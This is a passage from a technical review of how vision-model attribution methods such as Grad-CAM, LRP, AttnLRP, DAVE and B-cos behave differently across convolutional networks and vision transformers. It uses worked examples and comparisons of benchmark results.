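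In the COSE results, much of the difference between the convolutional networks' method rankings comes from Grad-CAM++. It scores 40% to 45% on ResNet-50, 60% to 67% on ConvNeXt and 57% to 60% on ViT-B/16. Someone who tested it only on ResNet-50 would reject it for the other two networks as well.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found similar instability among convolutional networks alone. They ranked eight methods on ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19 by removing pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy. Across three pairs of networks, three datasets and two orders of removal, the correlation between rankings was above 0.8 in only two of 18 comparisons. On ImageNet, when they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, LRP was the worst method on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Rankings hardly changed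 between later checkpoints of the same ResNet-18 training run, so a ranking may stay stable as one network trains further but not carry over to another convolutional network.

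## Which parts of the architecture change where attribution falls?

Researchers have proposed several architectural reasons why an attribution method that works on one network fails on another. Most come from reading the equations. Very few come from experiments that change one component and leave the rest of the network alone, so plausible mechanisms have often not been measured.

### Pooled feature maps and class tokens

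Grad-CAM fits ResNet-50 unusually well because the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer. If $w_k$ is the classifier's weight on feature map k, the derivative of the class score with respect to that map is $w_k/49$ at each of its 49 positions. Averaging the gradients therefore loses no information, and the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU divides the class score, minus the classifier's bias, exactly among the positions.

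ViT-B/16 has no such pooling, and its final patch tokens receive no gradient because the classifier takes only the class token as input. A Grad-CAM map computed from those tokens would be blank. Grad-CAM has to use the input of the last block or an earlier layer, where attention can still carry information from the patches to the class token.

This earlier layer creates a second problem. Suppose the last block has one attention head, and ignore the effect of the patches on the attention weights themselves. The class token gives patch j the attention weight $a_j$, and feature k raises the score by $u_k$ per unit once it reaches the class token. The derivative for feature k of patch j is then $a_j u_k$. Grad-CAM averages this over all patches, so every patch gets the same multiple of $u_k$ and the differences between the $a_j$ are lost. A patch with cat-like features can therefore get a high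 value even if it had almost no attention weight. The repeated butterfly in the DiFull test showed the same fault in convolutional networks. Weighting each position by its own gradient, as Layer-CAM does, would keep the $a_j$.

The zero gradient follows from the architecture, but none of these comparisons measured how much the choice of layer changes Grad-CAM's localisation on ViT-B/16. Stability results from Nishankar and colleagues suggest that implementation details like this matter a lot. Grad-CAM's maximum sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in their main run and 0.27 in a second implementation, and they attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer.

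Raghu and colleagues changed the readout directly by training one ViT with a class token and another that averages its patch tokens, as ResNet-50 does with its grid. With averaging, the final patch tokens matched their own image patches much less clearly. They also trained simple classifiers on single tokens. Classifiers trained on patch tokens did poorly in the network with a class token, but in the network with averaging, a classifier trained on one token was about as accurate as one that used all of them.

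Average pooling helps Grad-CAM by giving every patch token a gradient, but it may also hurt it, because each token holds more information about the rest of the image. A bright cell may then show that the image contains a cat more than it shows where the cat is. Raghu and colleagues measured the tokens, not attribution maps, so the effect on localisation scores is still a guess.

### Why Grad-CAM++ breaks down

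Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones. If Y is the class score and A the feature map, the weight at position (i, j) is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 Y/\partial A_{ij}^2}{2\,\partial^2 Y/\partial A_{ij}^2 + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}\,\partial^3 Y/\partial A_{ij}^3}$$

Nishankar and colleagues blame this ratio for the method's poor results on ViT-B/16. The denominator can pass through zero, which makes the weights enormous or flips their signs. They argue that global attention makes this likely because every patch adds a term to the sum and the terms differ in sign. They expect fewer terms and a stable denominator when attention is limited to local windows.

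The instability is well measured. On 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a median maximum sensitivity of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a worst value of 523, while plain Grad-CAM had a median of 0.24. On Swin-B, which uses windowed attention, both methods had a median of 0.18. But these figures describe the maps, and the benchmark does not report the denominator's values.

On every backbone except ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ used the final feature map, which comes after all the attention layers. The derivatives run from the score back through the classification head to that map, so they never pass through local or global attention. The type of attention therefore can't make the denominator unstable on MaxViT-S and stable on Swin-B, although it could still affect the values in the feature maps.

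The original derivation points to a simpler cause. Chattopadhay and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM++ in 2018, passed the class score through an exponential and treated the score as locally linear in the feature maps. The second and third derivatives then become powers of the ordinary gradient g. With $T_k$ as the sum of feature map k over all positions, the weight simplifies to

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}^2}{2g_{ij}^2 + T_k\,g_{ij}^3} = \frac{1}{2 + T_k\,g_{ij}}$$

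The pytorch-grad-cam library, which Nishankar and colleagues used for their main results, computes the version with powers and adds a tiny constant to the denominator. It never computes the higher derivatives of the softmax, so the benchmark's explanation doesn't match the code.

The simplified weight can still become very large in a ViT, where features can be negative and bring the denominator close to zero. This can't happen in ResNet-50, because its final feature maps come out of a ReLU, so $T_k$ is never negative. Since Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients, the denominator is always at least 2. In a ViT, if $T_k$ is −10, a gradient of 0.19 gives a weight of 10 and a gradient of 0.21 gives −10. A barely visible change to the image could therefore switch a weight from strongly positive to strongly negative.

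Swin-B also has negative features, but average pooling limits the problems they cause. The gradient there is $g = w_k/49$, so $T_k g$ equals $w_k$ times the map's mean, which is that feature's contribution to the class score. Many features contribute to the score, so $T_k g$ is usually much smaller than 2, and the weights stay near one half. On ViT-B/16, $T_k g$ is the gradient at one patch times the sum of the feature over all 196 patches, and it can be far larger when that patch is heavily attended.

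This account fits the results on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ResNet-50, but it is also untested. Recording $T_k g$ for the images with extreme sensitivities would show whether it is correct. Grad-CAM++ may fail for a different reason on MaxViT-S, where it gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. The features with positive gradients may have mostly negative values, in which case the final ReLU would set the whole map to zero.

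### Linear attention and EfficientViT

Grad-CAM's worst results in the benchmark are on the two EfficientViTs. These networks use linear attention, which computes one summary of the whole grid for every position to use, instead of comparing each pair of positions. Nishankar and colleagues think this makes the positions too similar for Grad-CAM to distinguish.

The strength of the final features varied less across the grid in EfficientViT than in Swin-B, though only 20 images were measured. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. Both networks have a 7 by 7 final grid, so resolution can't explain the difference.

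Grad-CAM's maps on EfficientViT-B2 are more concentrated than on Swin-B, with a sparseness of 0.75 against 0.46, and have sharp peaks in corners and on the background, although flat features might be expected to produce flat maps. Perhaps the positive and negative terms in Grad-CAM's weighted sum nearly cancel when the features are flat, so that small remainders determine where the peak falls. The maps are also less stable, with a median maximum sensitivity of 0.89 on EfficientViT-B1, which fits this explanation.

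The classifier seems to use the object. Occlusion, which needs no feature maps, puts its highest-scoring pixel inside the object's bounding box in 96% of images on EfficientViT-B1. Grad-CAM's focus on the corners is therefore probably a failure of the method rather than a sign that the network relies on them.

These networks also have an unusual part besides linear attention. In timm, the model library used in the benchmark, EfficientViT has another 1 by 1 convolution and a nonlinear activation between its last feature map and the pooling. Grad-CAM's use of one weight per feature map is therefore only an approximation, as on VGG-16. Computing Grad-CAM after that convolution would be an easy test of this explanation. Testing linear attention itself would take more work, since it requires two networks that differ only in their type of attention.

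### How attention and normalisation break LRP

LRP's simplest rule gives the same result as gradient × input on a ReLU network without biases, where the relevance adds up to the class score. Gradient × input therefore shows how the rule behaves when applied unchanged to a transformer.

Take a class token that attends to two patches, each with a single feature, $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 2$. Let the attention weights be the softmax of $c x_1$ and $c x_2$ with c = 0.549, which makes them 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. Its derivative has two parts:

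$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = a_i + c\,a_i\,(x_i - y)$$

The first part is the effect of the patch's content at the current attention weight. The second arises because changing the patch also changes its attention weight. The derivatives are 0.956 and 0.044, so gradient × input assigns 3.82 to the first patch and 0.09 to the second. These add up to 3.91 instead of 3.5.

Layer normalisation causes a more extreme failure. It subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. For a token with features 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. If the score is the first output, it equals 1. Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number leaves the outputs unchanged, and gradient × input sums to zero for any function with this property, so the total relevance is 0 even though the score is 1.

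The cancellation in the small example also occurs in ViT-B/16, which normalises the class token just before the classifier. If we ignore a small constant in the normalisation, gradient × activation for the class token at the normalisation's input sums to zero for every image and every class. Supporting and opposing relevance are therefore equal in size, and taking absolute values before scoring counts both.

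In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed the simplest fix, which is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation's standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. In the attention example, the patches then get 0.75 × 4 = 3 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which add up to 3.5. In the normalisation example, subtracting the mean leaves half the difference between the features, so the features get 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. The Routing Game in *Playing the Network Backward* treats attention the same way.

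The cost is that the map can't explain why the class token attended to a patch. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to include this. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the patch's content. It then replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the current input. If $Z_i$ is the attention logit, $A_i$ the weight after the softmax and $R_{A_i}$ the relevance of that weight, the rule described by Nishankar and colleagues works out as

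$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

In the example, the patches' contents receive relevance of 1.5 and 0.25, and their attention weights receive the same amounts. The rule turns the attention weights' relevance into 0.41 and −0.21 at the logits. Half of each logit's relevance goes to the patch and half to the class token's query, so the patches end up with 1.71 and 0.15. Much of the original 3.5 doesn't reach the patches because the constant term in the linear approximation absorbs relevance. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP passes each feature's relevance straight through.

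Chefer and colleagues rescale relevance at each product to keep its total constant, and don't follow it through the softmax. In every layer, they multiply the relevance of the attention weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, keep the positive results and average over heads. In the example, the gradients are 4 and 2, so multiplying gives 6 and 0.5. They then combine the layers much as attention rollout does, but the gradients make the result depend on the class.

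| Rule | First patch | Second patch | First patch's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.82 | 0.09 | 98% |
| Fixed attention weights | 3.00 | 0.50 | 86% |
| AttnLRP | 1.71 | 0.15 | 92% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 6.00 | 0.50 | 92% |

If the first patch is the object, the unrepaired rule gets the best AL here, at 0.98, so conservation does not guarantee a higher localisation score. Conservation mainly lets the numbers be read as parts of the class score. The rules also differ somewhat in what they count as a patch's contribution.

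The size of the effect on real maps depends on the method's other settings. In the comparison of the three backbones, replacing fixed attention weights with ordinary gradients lowered the Routing Game's AL by 0.087 at the settings chosen for localisation. At the settings chosen for faithfulness, the same change lowered AL only from 0.549 to 0.543. Ordinary gradients also gave worse faithfulness in all nine comparisons, four of them significantly. Fixing the attention weights leaves out part of the derivative, but this doesn't seem to have made the maps less faithful by these tests.

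### The patch grid in pixel-level maps

A ViT multiplies every 16 by 16 patch by the same matrix to make its token. In the backward pass, this matrix also converts the gradient at each token into gradients at the pixels. If it gives a large weight to the top-left pixel of a patch, for example, the top-left pixel of every patch tends to be bright in the gradient map. This produces a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, whatever the image shows.

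For example, a row of four pixels might be split into two patches, with weights 1 and 3 on the two pixels in each patch. If the gradients at the two tokens are 2 and 1, the pixel gradients are 2, 6, 1 and 3. The second pixel in each patch has three times the gradient of the first only because of its position in the patch. The gradient also drops sharply from 6 to 1 at the border between the patches, because no token includes pixels from both. Convolutional filters usually overlap, so neighbouring pixels share most of their connections.

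*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the pattern by moving the image relative to the grid. It computes maps for slightly shifted and rotated copies of the image, reverses the shift and rotation in each map, and averages the maps. In the four-pixel example, shifting by one pixel swaps the weights 1 and 3. If the token gradients stay about the same, each pixel gets an average weight of 2 and the artificial pattern disappears.

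DAVE also drops the part of each layer's derivative that comes from changes in attention, normalisation and activation gates. For attention, this is the second term in the earlier formula. DAVE adds noise to the image, averages over 50 altered copies and multiplies the result by the original pixels. By default, it uses random horizontal flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image. Wróbel and colleagues chose this rotation range because it changed the class probabilities relatively little.

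Their results for networks with a convolutional stem (a few ordinary convolutions before the transformer) support the idea that patch embedding is part of the problem. They tested B-cos ViTs, which are designed so that their own weights explain their output. On 2 by 2 grids of photographs, the built-in explanation put 79.7% of its positive attribution in the right cell without the stem and 87.7% with it. DAVE raised the first figure by 4.3 points and the second by only 0.8. The stem seems to provide some of the same improvement as averaging, although the two networks were trained separately and may differ in other ways.

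*Playing the Network Backward* has a cleaner test because it adds the same kind of averaging to the Routing Game without changing its other settings. These are the scores on ViT-B/16:

| Settings | AL | Pointing game | Top-k | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for localisation | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 7.48 |
| The same, with averaging | 0.711 | 0.846 | 0.842 | 7.82 |
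| Chosen for faithfulness | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 6.78 |
| The same, with averaging | 0.557 | 0.800 | 0.791 | 7.69 |

Averaging hardly changes AL but raises top-k intersection by about 0.05 in both cases. We would expect this if the grid pattern mostly moves attribution around inside a patch, which changes the ranking of single pixels a lot but changes the total on a cat only if the patch crosses the cat's outline. The grid pattern is therefore a poor explanation for low AL on a ViT. The worse pixel-flipping results suggest that a cleaner-looking map isn't necessarily more faithful.

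### Why DAVE has two very different scores

Wróbel and colleagues report that DAVE puts 78.6% of its positive attribution inside the bounding box on ViT-B/16. *Playing the Network Backward* gives it an AL of only 0.491. The two studies also rank the methods differently:

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Share in box, Wróbel and colleagues | AL in mask, *Playing the Network Backward* |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.808 | 0.615 |
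| DAVE | 0.786 | 0.491 |
| AttnLRP | 0.608 | 0.644 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.585 | 0.458 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.560 | 0.517 |

The target explains part of the drop, since boxes include much more background than masks. But an object's mask lies inside its box, so the same map can't have less attribution in the box than in the mask. AttnLRP scores 0.608 for the box in one study and 0.644 for the mask in the other, so the studies must also differ in their maps, images or treatment of signs.

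Wróbel and colleagues explained the predicted class, using the original developers' checkpoints and the ImageNet validation set. *Playing the Network Backward* explained the labelled class, using torchvision's checkpoint and 565 images from 50 classes. Wróbel and colleagues also dropped negative attribution, while *Playing the Network Backward* took absolute values. Taking absolute values could lower DAVE's score in particular, because DAVE multiplies by the pixel values, which produces a signed map, and any negative attribution outside the object then counts against it.

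Restoring DAVE's published default settings probably wouldn't raise the AL of 0.491 much in this implementation. The tested version had no rotations or shifts, which are DAVE's main remedy for the patch grid. Its horizontal flips don't replace them, because a flipped 224 by 224 image has its patch borders in the same places. But the search on the 50 validation images included the defaults, and they did worse than the chosen version. The larger validation set from PASCAL VOC also led to a version without rotations or shifts.

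The checkpoint, the signs of the attribution values and the change from boxes to masks are more likely reasons, but nobody has varied them one at a time. The easiest first test would be to set negative values in the existing maps to zero and score the maps again.

On grids of photographs, DAVE scores 60.2% on ViT-B/16, slightly ahead of AttnLRP at 58.4%. Its lead is larger on DeiT-III, where it scores 65.8% against 53.8%. DAVE may therefore separate classes well even if much of its attribution falls outside the object's outline.

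### Global attention and where tokens store information

In a convolutional network, a cell in the final grid gets most of its information from the area around it. In a ViT, any patch can send information to any other patch in every layer. A map made from late tokens could therefore highlight a piece of sky because the token at that position holds information about the bird beside it.

Raghu and colleagues found that in ViTs trained on a very large set of images, some heads in the lowest layers attended only to nearby patches, while others attended across the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads were global. The researchers also computed each pixel's effect on the centre of a layer's grid. The area of influence grew gradually through the layers of ResNets, but in the ViT it became much more global about halfway through.

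This mixing doesn't erase location, since the final patch tokens were still similar to their own image patches. The shortcut connection around each layer probably preserves it. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the vector carried by the shortcut with the size of the layer's update to it. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, updates were relatively large for the patch tokens and small for the class token. In the second half this reversed, so the patch tokens passed through mostly unchanged while the class token took in new information. Removing the shortcuts from one block made the representations before and after it very different.

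ResNet features at the final layer matched their own image locations less clearly than the ViT's tokens did. The common view that convolutional features keep precise locations while transformer tokens lose them is wrong for these networks. But similarity to a patch, measured over many images, doesn't show that a token contains information only from that patch, and the comparison didn't score any attribution maps.

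Global attention alone does not explain why plain gradients localise poorly on transformers either. Swin-B restricts attention to local windows, yet in the eight-backbone benchmark its gradient maps score no better against exact masks than those of ViT-B/16. MobileViT-v2, which relies heavily on convolutions, does about as well as ResNet-50. MaxViT-S also contains convolutions but does as badly as Swin-B, so no single component separates the good results from the bad ones.

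Nishankar and colleagues suggest that Swin's windows cause a different problem. VarGrad's maximum sensitivity was 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2, and they hypothesise that noise pushes tokens across window borders. This can't be right as stated, because noise changes pixel values but not token positions. The windows could still matter in some other way, but a few images with extreme gradients dominate the average, so the difference between the two scores is weak evidence for any mechanism.

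### High-norm tokens and registers

Some patch tokens stop representing their own patch. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues found a small number of tokens with unusually high norms in several large ViTs, including DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. These tokens appeared mostly in uniform background such as sky. They were worse than other tokens at predicting their own position and pixels, but better at predicting the class of the whole image. The researchers concluded that the network uses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

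This could distort several kinds of attribution map. If the class token attends to such a patch, attention rollout highlights the sky, although the information may have come from the bird. Grad-CAM could make the same error because it multiplies gradients by feature values, which are very large in these tokens. A localisation metric would then count the attribution as background, while a method that traces relevance back to the pixels might still assign it to the bird.

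To remove the large values in patch tokens, Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. Networks trained with registers no longer produced these values. With registers, an object-finding method that uses the patch tokens worked much better on DINOv2 but slightly worse on OpenCLIP, so cleaner feature maps don't always make objects easier to find.

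Registers originally required retraining the network. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues traced high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and moved those neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token while the network was running. This would allow a direct test of the effect on attribution, by comparing maps from the same trained network on the same images before and after the change. The comparisons on ImageNet-S don't include such a test, so high-norm tokens are only a possible reason for the low scores there.

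An attribution method can also avoid the artefact without changing the network. LeGrad adds up gradients with respect to the attention maps of different layers, and Wróbel and colleagues credit it with filtering out the artefact. On a ViT trained with DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, LeGrad put 82.3% of its attribution in the bounding box. On grids of photographs it scored only 29.0%, compared with 25% for an even map. It apparently finds objects quite well in this network but hardly distinguishes between classes.

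### Coarse grids and blur

Enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse grid to image size spreads attribution near an object's edge into the background. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, the enlarged maps also show square blocks. Nishankar and colleagues traced these to the 7 by 7 grid by showing that the block edges match the grid cells. The blocks therefore don't come from Swin's attention windows, which PVT-v2 doesn't have.

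The loss of AL is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a square object covers exactly n by n cells away from the image border, and Grad-CAM gives all of those cells the same value and every other cell zero. After bilinear enlargement, the share of attribution still on the object is

$$\mathrm{AL} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{4n}\Big)^2$$

A 96-by-96-pixel square covers 18% of the picture, the average area of the masks. It spans three cells in each direction on ResNet-50's grid and six on VGG-16's, so the highest possible AL for this even map is 0.84 on ResNet-50 and 0.92 on VGG-16. For an object the size of a single cell, it falls to 0.56.

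In *Playing the Network Backward*, VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps have a lower AL than ResNet-50's (0.557 against 0.664), even though blur alone should give VGG-16 an advantage. ResNet-50 also stays ahead in the pointing game, by 0.959 to 0.920, after both sets of maps are averaged over 16 by 16 cells.

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is probably not the main reason VGG-16 has a lower AL than ResNet-50. Averaging gives each feature map a single weight, which misses any differences between positions that arise from VGG-16's fully connected layers. If this were the main problem, Layer-CAM should raise VGG-16's AL, since it gives every position its own weight. But Layer-CAM's AL on VGG-16 is 0.544, slightly lower than Grad-CAM's, and its pointing-game score is 0.720, compared with 0.830 for Grad-CAM. Layer-CAM's AL on ResNet-50 is 0.649, so the gap between the networks is almost the same as with Grad-CAM.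 The content of the feature maps and the training that produced them are more likely explanations.

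## How do training and model size change localisation scores?

Comparing two downloaded networks mixes the effects of architecture and training, because each checkpoint has its own training data, loss function and schedule. Changing only the weights shows how much training alone can affect localisation scores. In some experiments, this effect is larger than any difference between ViT-B/16 and VGG-16 on ImageNet-S.

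### Starting weights

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, trained ViT-B/16 on four medical tasks from four sets of starting weights. One set was random, and the other three came from pretraining on ImageNet with class labels ("supervised"), with DINO, or with MAE, which hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in.

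Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images per task. The researchers then scored each map in two ways. They played the pointing game, and they measured the IoU between the expert's box and the tightest box around the map's highest 5% of pixels. These are the results for the method of Chefer and colleagues, with the pointing game first and IoU second:

| Task | Random | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
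|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the colon | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.63 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| Breast tumours | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.28 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.08 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 0.72 / 0.34 | 0.92 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.62 |
| Bone abnormalities | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.39 |

The three pretrained networks are within 1.6 percentage points of each other in accuracy on each task, but their maps differ a lot. On the polyp images, the supervised and MAE networks are both more than 99% accurate but score 0.54 and 0.98 respectively on the pointing game. With 50 images, a score of 0.54 has a standard error of about 0.07, so sampling noise can't explain the gap.

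Grad-CAM also hit the polyp more often with the MAE start (0.56) than with the supervised start (0.38), as did the class token's attention (0.96 versus 0.36). Agreement between three methods makes it more likely that the supervised network really uses other parts of the image, but all three draw on the attention layers and could share a fault.

No initialisation is best on every task and metric. MAE localises best on polyps, but on bones it localises worst of the three pretrained initialisations despite having the highest accuracy. Averaged over the four tasks, DINO has the best pointing-game score of the three but the worst IoU.

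A single score can be misleading. On the oesophagus images, the attention map from the random start hits the box 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the supervised start, yet the random start classifies only 69% of images correctly, compared with 85%. Chung and colleagues warn that the boxes for this task are often large, which inflates the scores. The order reverses for IoU, which is 0.36 for the random start and 0.59 for the supervised start.

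### The final classifier's loss

Localisation can also change when the backbone stays the same. *How to Probe* froze pretrained networks and trained only a new linear classifier on top, with one of two losses. The usual cross-entropy loss applies a softmax, so the classes share a total probability of 1, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

Softmax leaves the classifier's weights partly undetermined. Let a be the backbone's output and $w_k$ the weights for class k. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights leaves every probability unchanged:

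$$\frac{e^{(w_c+v)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+v)\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}}$$

Attribution maps can change even when predictions don't, because most methods explain the class score before the softmax. Suppose a picture has a cat in one half and a bus in the other. The cat half contributes 4 to the "cat" score and the bus half contributes 0, so all the attribution is on the cat's half. Now suppose each half contributes 4 more to every class's score. The contributions to the "cat" score become 8 and 4, so only 67% of the attribution is on the cat's half. The predictions stay the same because every class's score has risen by the same amount.

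Two classifiers built to be equivalent in this way scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid pointing game when LRP was used to explain the same class in each. Binary cross-entropy removes the freedom to raise every score, since doing so would make the network predict that wrong classes are present.

These are grid scores in percent for the two losses. MoCo and BYOL, like DINO, learn from unlabelled images:

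| Frozen backbone | Map | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DINO | LRP | 52 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | LRP | 50 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | LRP | 48 | 66 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | LRP | 19 | 51 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | LRP | 9 | 32 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | Chefer and colleagues | 34 | 50 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | Chefer and colleagues | 31 | 43 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | Chefer and colleagues | 48 | 52 |

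Changing the loss shifted ViT-B/16's classification accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but the gain in localisation depends on the attribution method. Gradient × input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on ordinary ResNet-50s with self-supervised pretraining.

Attention rollout provides a check on the transformer results because it doesn't use the class score. A new classifier on a frozen backbone therefore can't change its map, yet its reported grid score rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the choice of images or a modified form of rollout. This makes the 4-point gain for MoCo v3 weak evidence that the loss affects the score, but the gains of 12 and 16 points are much larger than the discrepancy.

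The effect nearly disappears on ordinary ImageNet photographs. With the method of Chefer and colleagues, binary cross-entropy raised the share of attribution inside the bounding box by at most 1.1 points over all images and at most 2.3 points for boxes covering less than a quarter of the image. This makes sense if v mostly adds attribution to whatever object is present, since a typical photograph has only one object, while a grid also has three wrong ones. The loss seems to affect how well a map separates classes much more than how well it locates an object.

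*How to Probe* concludes that the classifier's training matters much more than the pretraining, but its results for ordinary networks support a weaker claim. With binary cross-entropy, LRP's score on ResNet-50 ranges from 32% to 92% depending on the pretraining. That 60-point range is wider than LRP's largest gain from changing the loss, 40 points. For small boxes on ViT-B/16, switching from supervised pretraining to DINO raises the score from 26.4% to 40.2% under the same cross-entropy loss.

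Explaining the class score minus the average score of all classes cancels v, which would remove the ambiguity without retraining, at least for methods that are linear in the final weights. In the example with the cat and the bus, both versions of the classifier then give 2 for the cat's half and −2 for the other. This would help when comparing downloaded checkpoints, because some ImageNet recipes use binary cross-entropy and others don't.

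### Networks built to align with their input

B-cos networks go further and change the layers themselves, so that training pushes the weights to resemble relevant patterns in the input. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by its weights w and sums the results. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1, giving ŵ, and shrinks the output when the two vectors point in different directions:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat w^{T}x\;\big|\cos(x,\hat w)\big|^{B-1}$$

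With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit with weights of length 1. For an input of length 10, weights with a cosine of 0.9 give an output of 9, and weights with a cosine of 0.3 give 3. With B = 2, the outputs become 8.1 and 0.9, so the poorly aligned unit has almost no influence. The output can never exceed the length of the input, and equals it only when the vectors align perfectly. To produce a high score for "cat", a network must therefore align its weights with what cat pictures contain.

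For a given image, each layer acts as a matrix, so the network reduces to a single matrix W(x) times the image. Multiplying each entry in the row for "cat" by its pixel value gives the network's built-in attribution map. Attention also has this form once the attention weights are fixed, so the idea extends to ViTs, although the map leaves out the contribution of the positional encodings.

In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) varied only B in a small convolutional network. Larger values clearly improved grid localisation but slightly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5.

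They also trained B-cos and ordinary ViTs of four sizes, from about 6 million parameters (Tiny) to about 300 million (Large), with the same schedule. The grid scores below are for 2 by 2 grids, where an even map scores 25%:

| Size | B-cos accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Built-in map, B-cos | Integrated Gradients, B-cos | Integrated Gradients, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 60.0 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
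| Small | 69.2 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 |
| Base | 74.4 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| Large | 75.1 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 56.3 | 41.8 |

At Base size, the built-in map of a B-cos ViT scores 32.5 points higher than Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ViT. About 13 of those points come from changing the network, since Integrated Gradients improves from 42.1% on the ordinary ViT to 55.2% on the B-cos ViT. The other 19 come from replacing Integrated Gradients with the built-in map. With a convolutional stem, the built-in map reaches 86.5%, but Integrated Gradients on the ordinary ViT stays at 42.0%.

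*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) reports that built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as the best other method on the same B-cos ViTs. That method was attention rollout, which averages 25% on such grids whatever the network does. The built-in maps must therefore have scored about 62%, and the ratio is large partly because the alternatives scored poorly.

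A B-cos network also needs the right loss to localise well. In *How to Probe*, the built-in map of a supervised B-cos ResNet-50 scored 15% with a cross-entropy classifier and 87% with binary cross-entropy. Böhle and colleagues found that localisation could fail even with the right loss. In some networks, the edges of the image raised the score of every class, and the object lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The maps correctly showed the edges as positive evidence. Raising the training target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, made the networks more likely to use objects as positive evidence, and the maps shifted to the objects.

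Localisation can get worse even as classification improves. Training the B-cos ResNet-50 for longer and with more data augmentation raised its accuracy from 75.9% to 79.5% but lowered its grid score from 90.2% to 86.2%. On ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 3.6 points while the grid score fell by 6.

### ViT-B and ViT-L

The table of B-cos results is also one of the cleaner tests of model size, because the attribution method and training recipe stay the same. Size makes little difference to the score of Integrated Gradients on ordinary ViTs, which stays between 39.8% and 42.1% from Tiny to Large, although the largest network has roughly fifty times as many parameters as the smallest.

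*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for another pair of networks, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. With Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method for transformers, the pointing-game score was 0.866 on ViT-B/16 and only 0.491 on ViT-L/16. With a second method, LIMA, the scores were 0.824 and 0.834.

LIMA uses the network's outputs but not its internal values. It divides the image into regions and reveals them one at a time, each time choosing the region that most improves a score based on those outputs. The score rises if the visible regions support the predicted class and if removing them reduces support for that class. The search stops once the visible regions alone give the class a high enough probability.

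The two pointing games measure different things. For LIMA, Jiao and colleagues count a hit if any part of the final set of regions overlaps the bounding box, and on the original networks this set covers 55% to 57% of the image. A set that large can hardly avoid overlapping most objects. The highest score in their experiments, 0.922, came from a variant whose regions covered 81% of the image.

The share of LIMA's regions that lies inside the box is more informative, and it is also nearly equal for the two networks, at 0.551 and 0.555. For Grad-ECLIP, the share of attribution inside the box drops from 0.740 on ViT-B/16 to 0.448 on ViT-L/16. Since LIMA's regions seem about equally well placed for both networks, the drop is more likely due to a problem with Grad-ECLIP on ViT-L/16 than to a change in what the network uses. High-norm tokens could be the cause, but this is untested. The two checkpoints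 may also differ in pretraining, so the drop may not be an effect of size.

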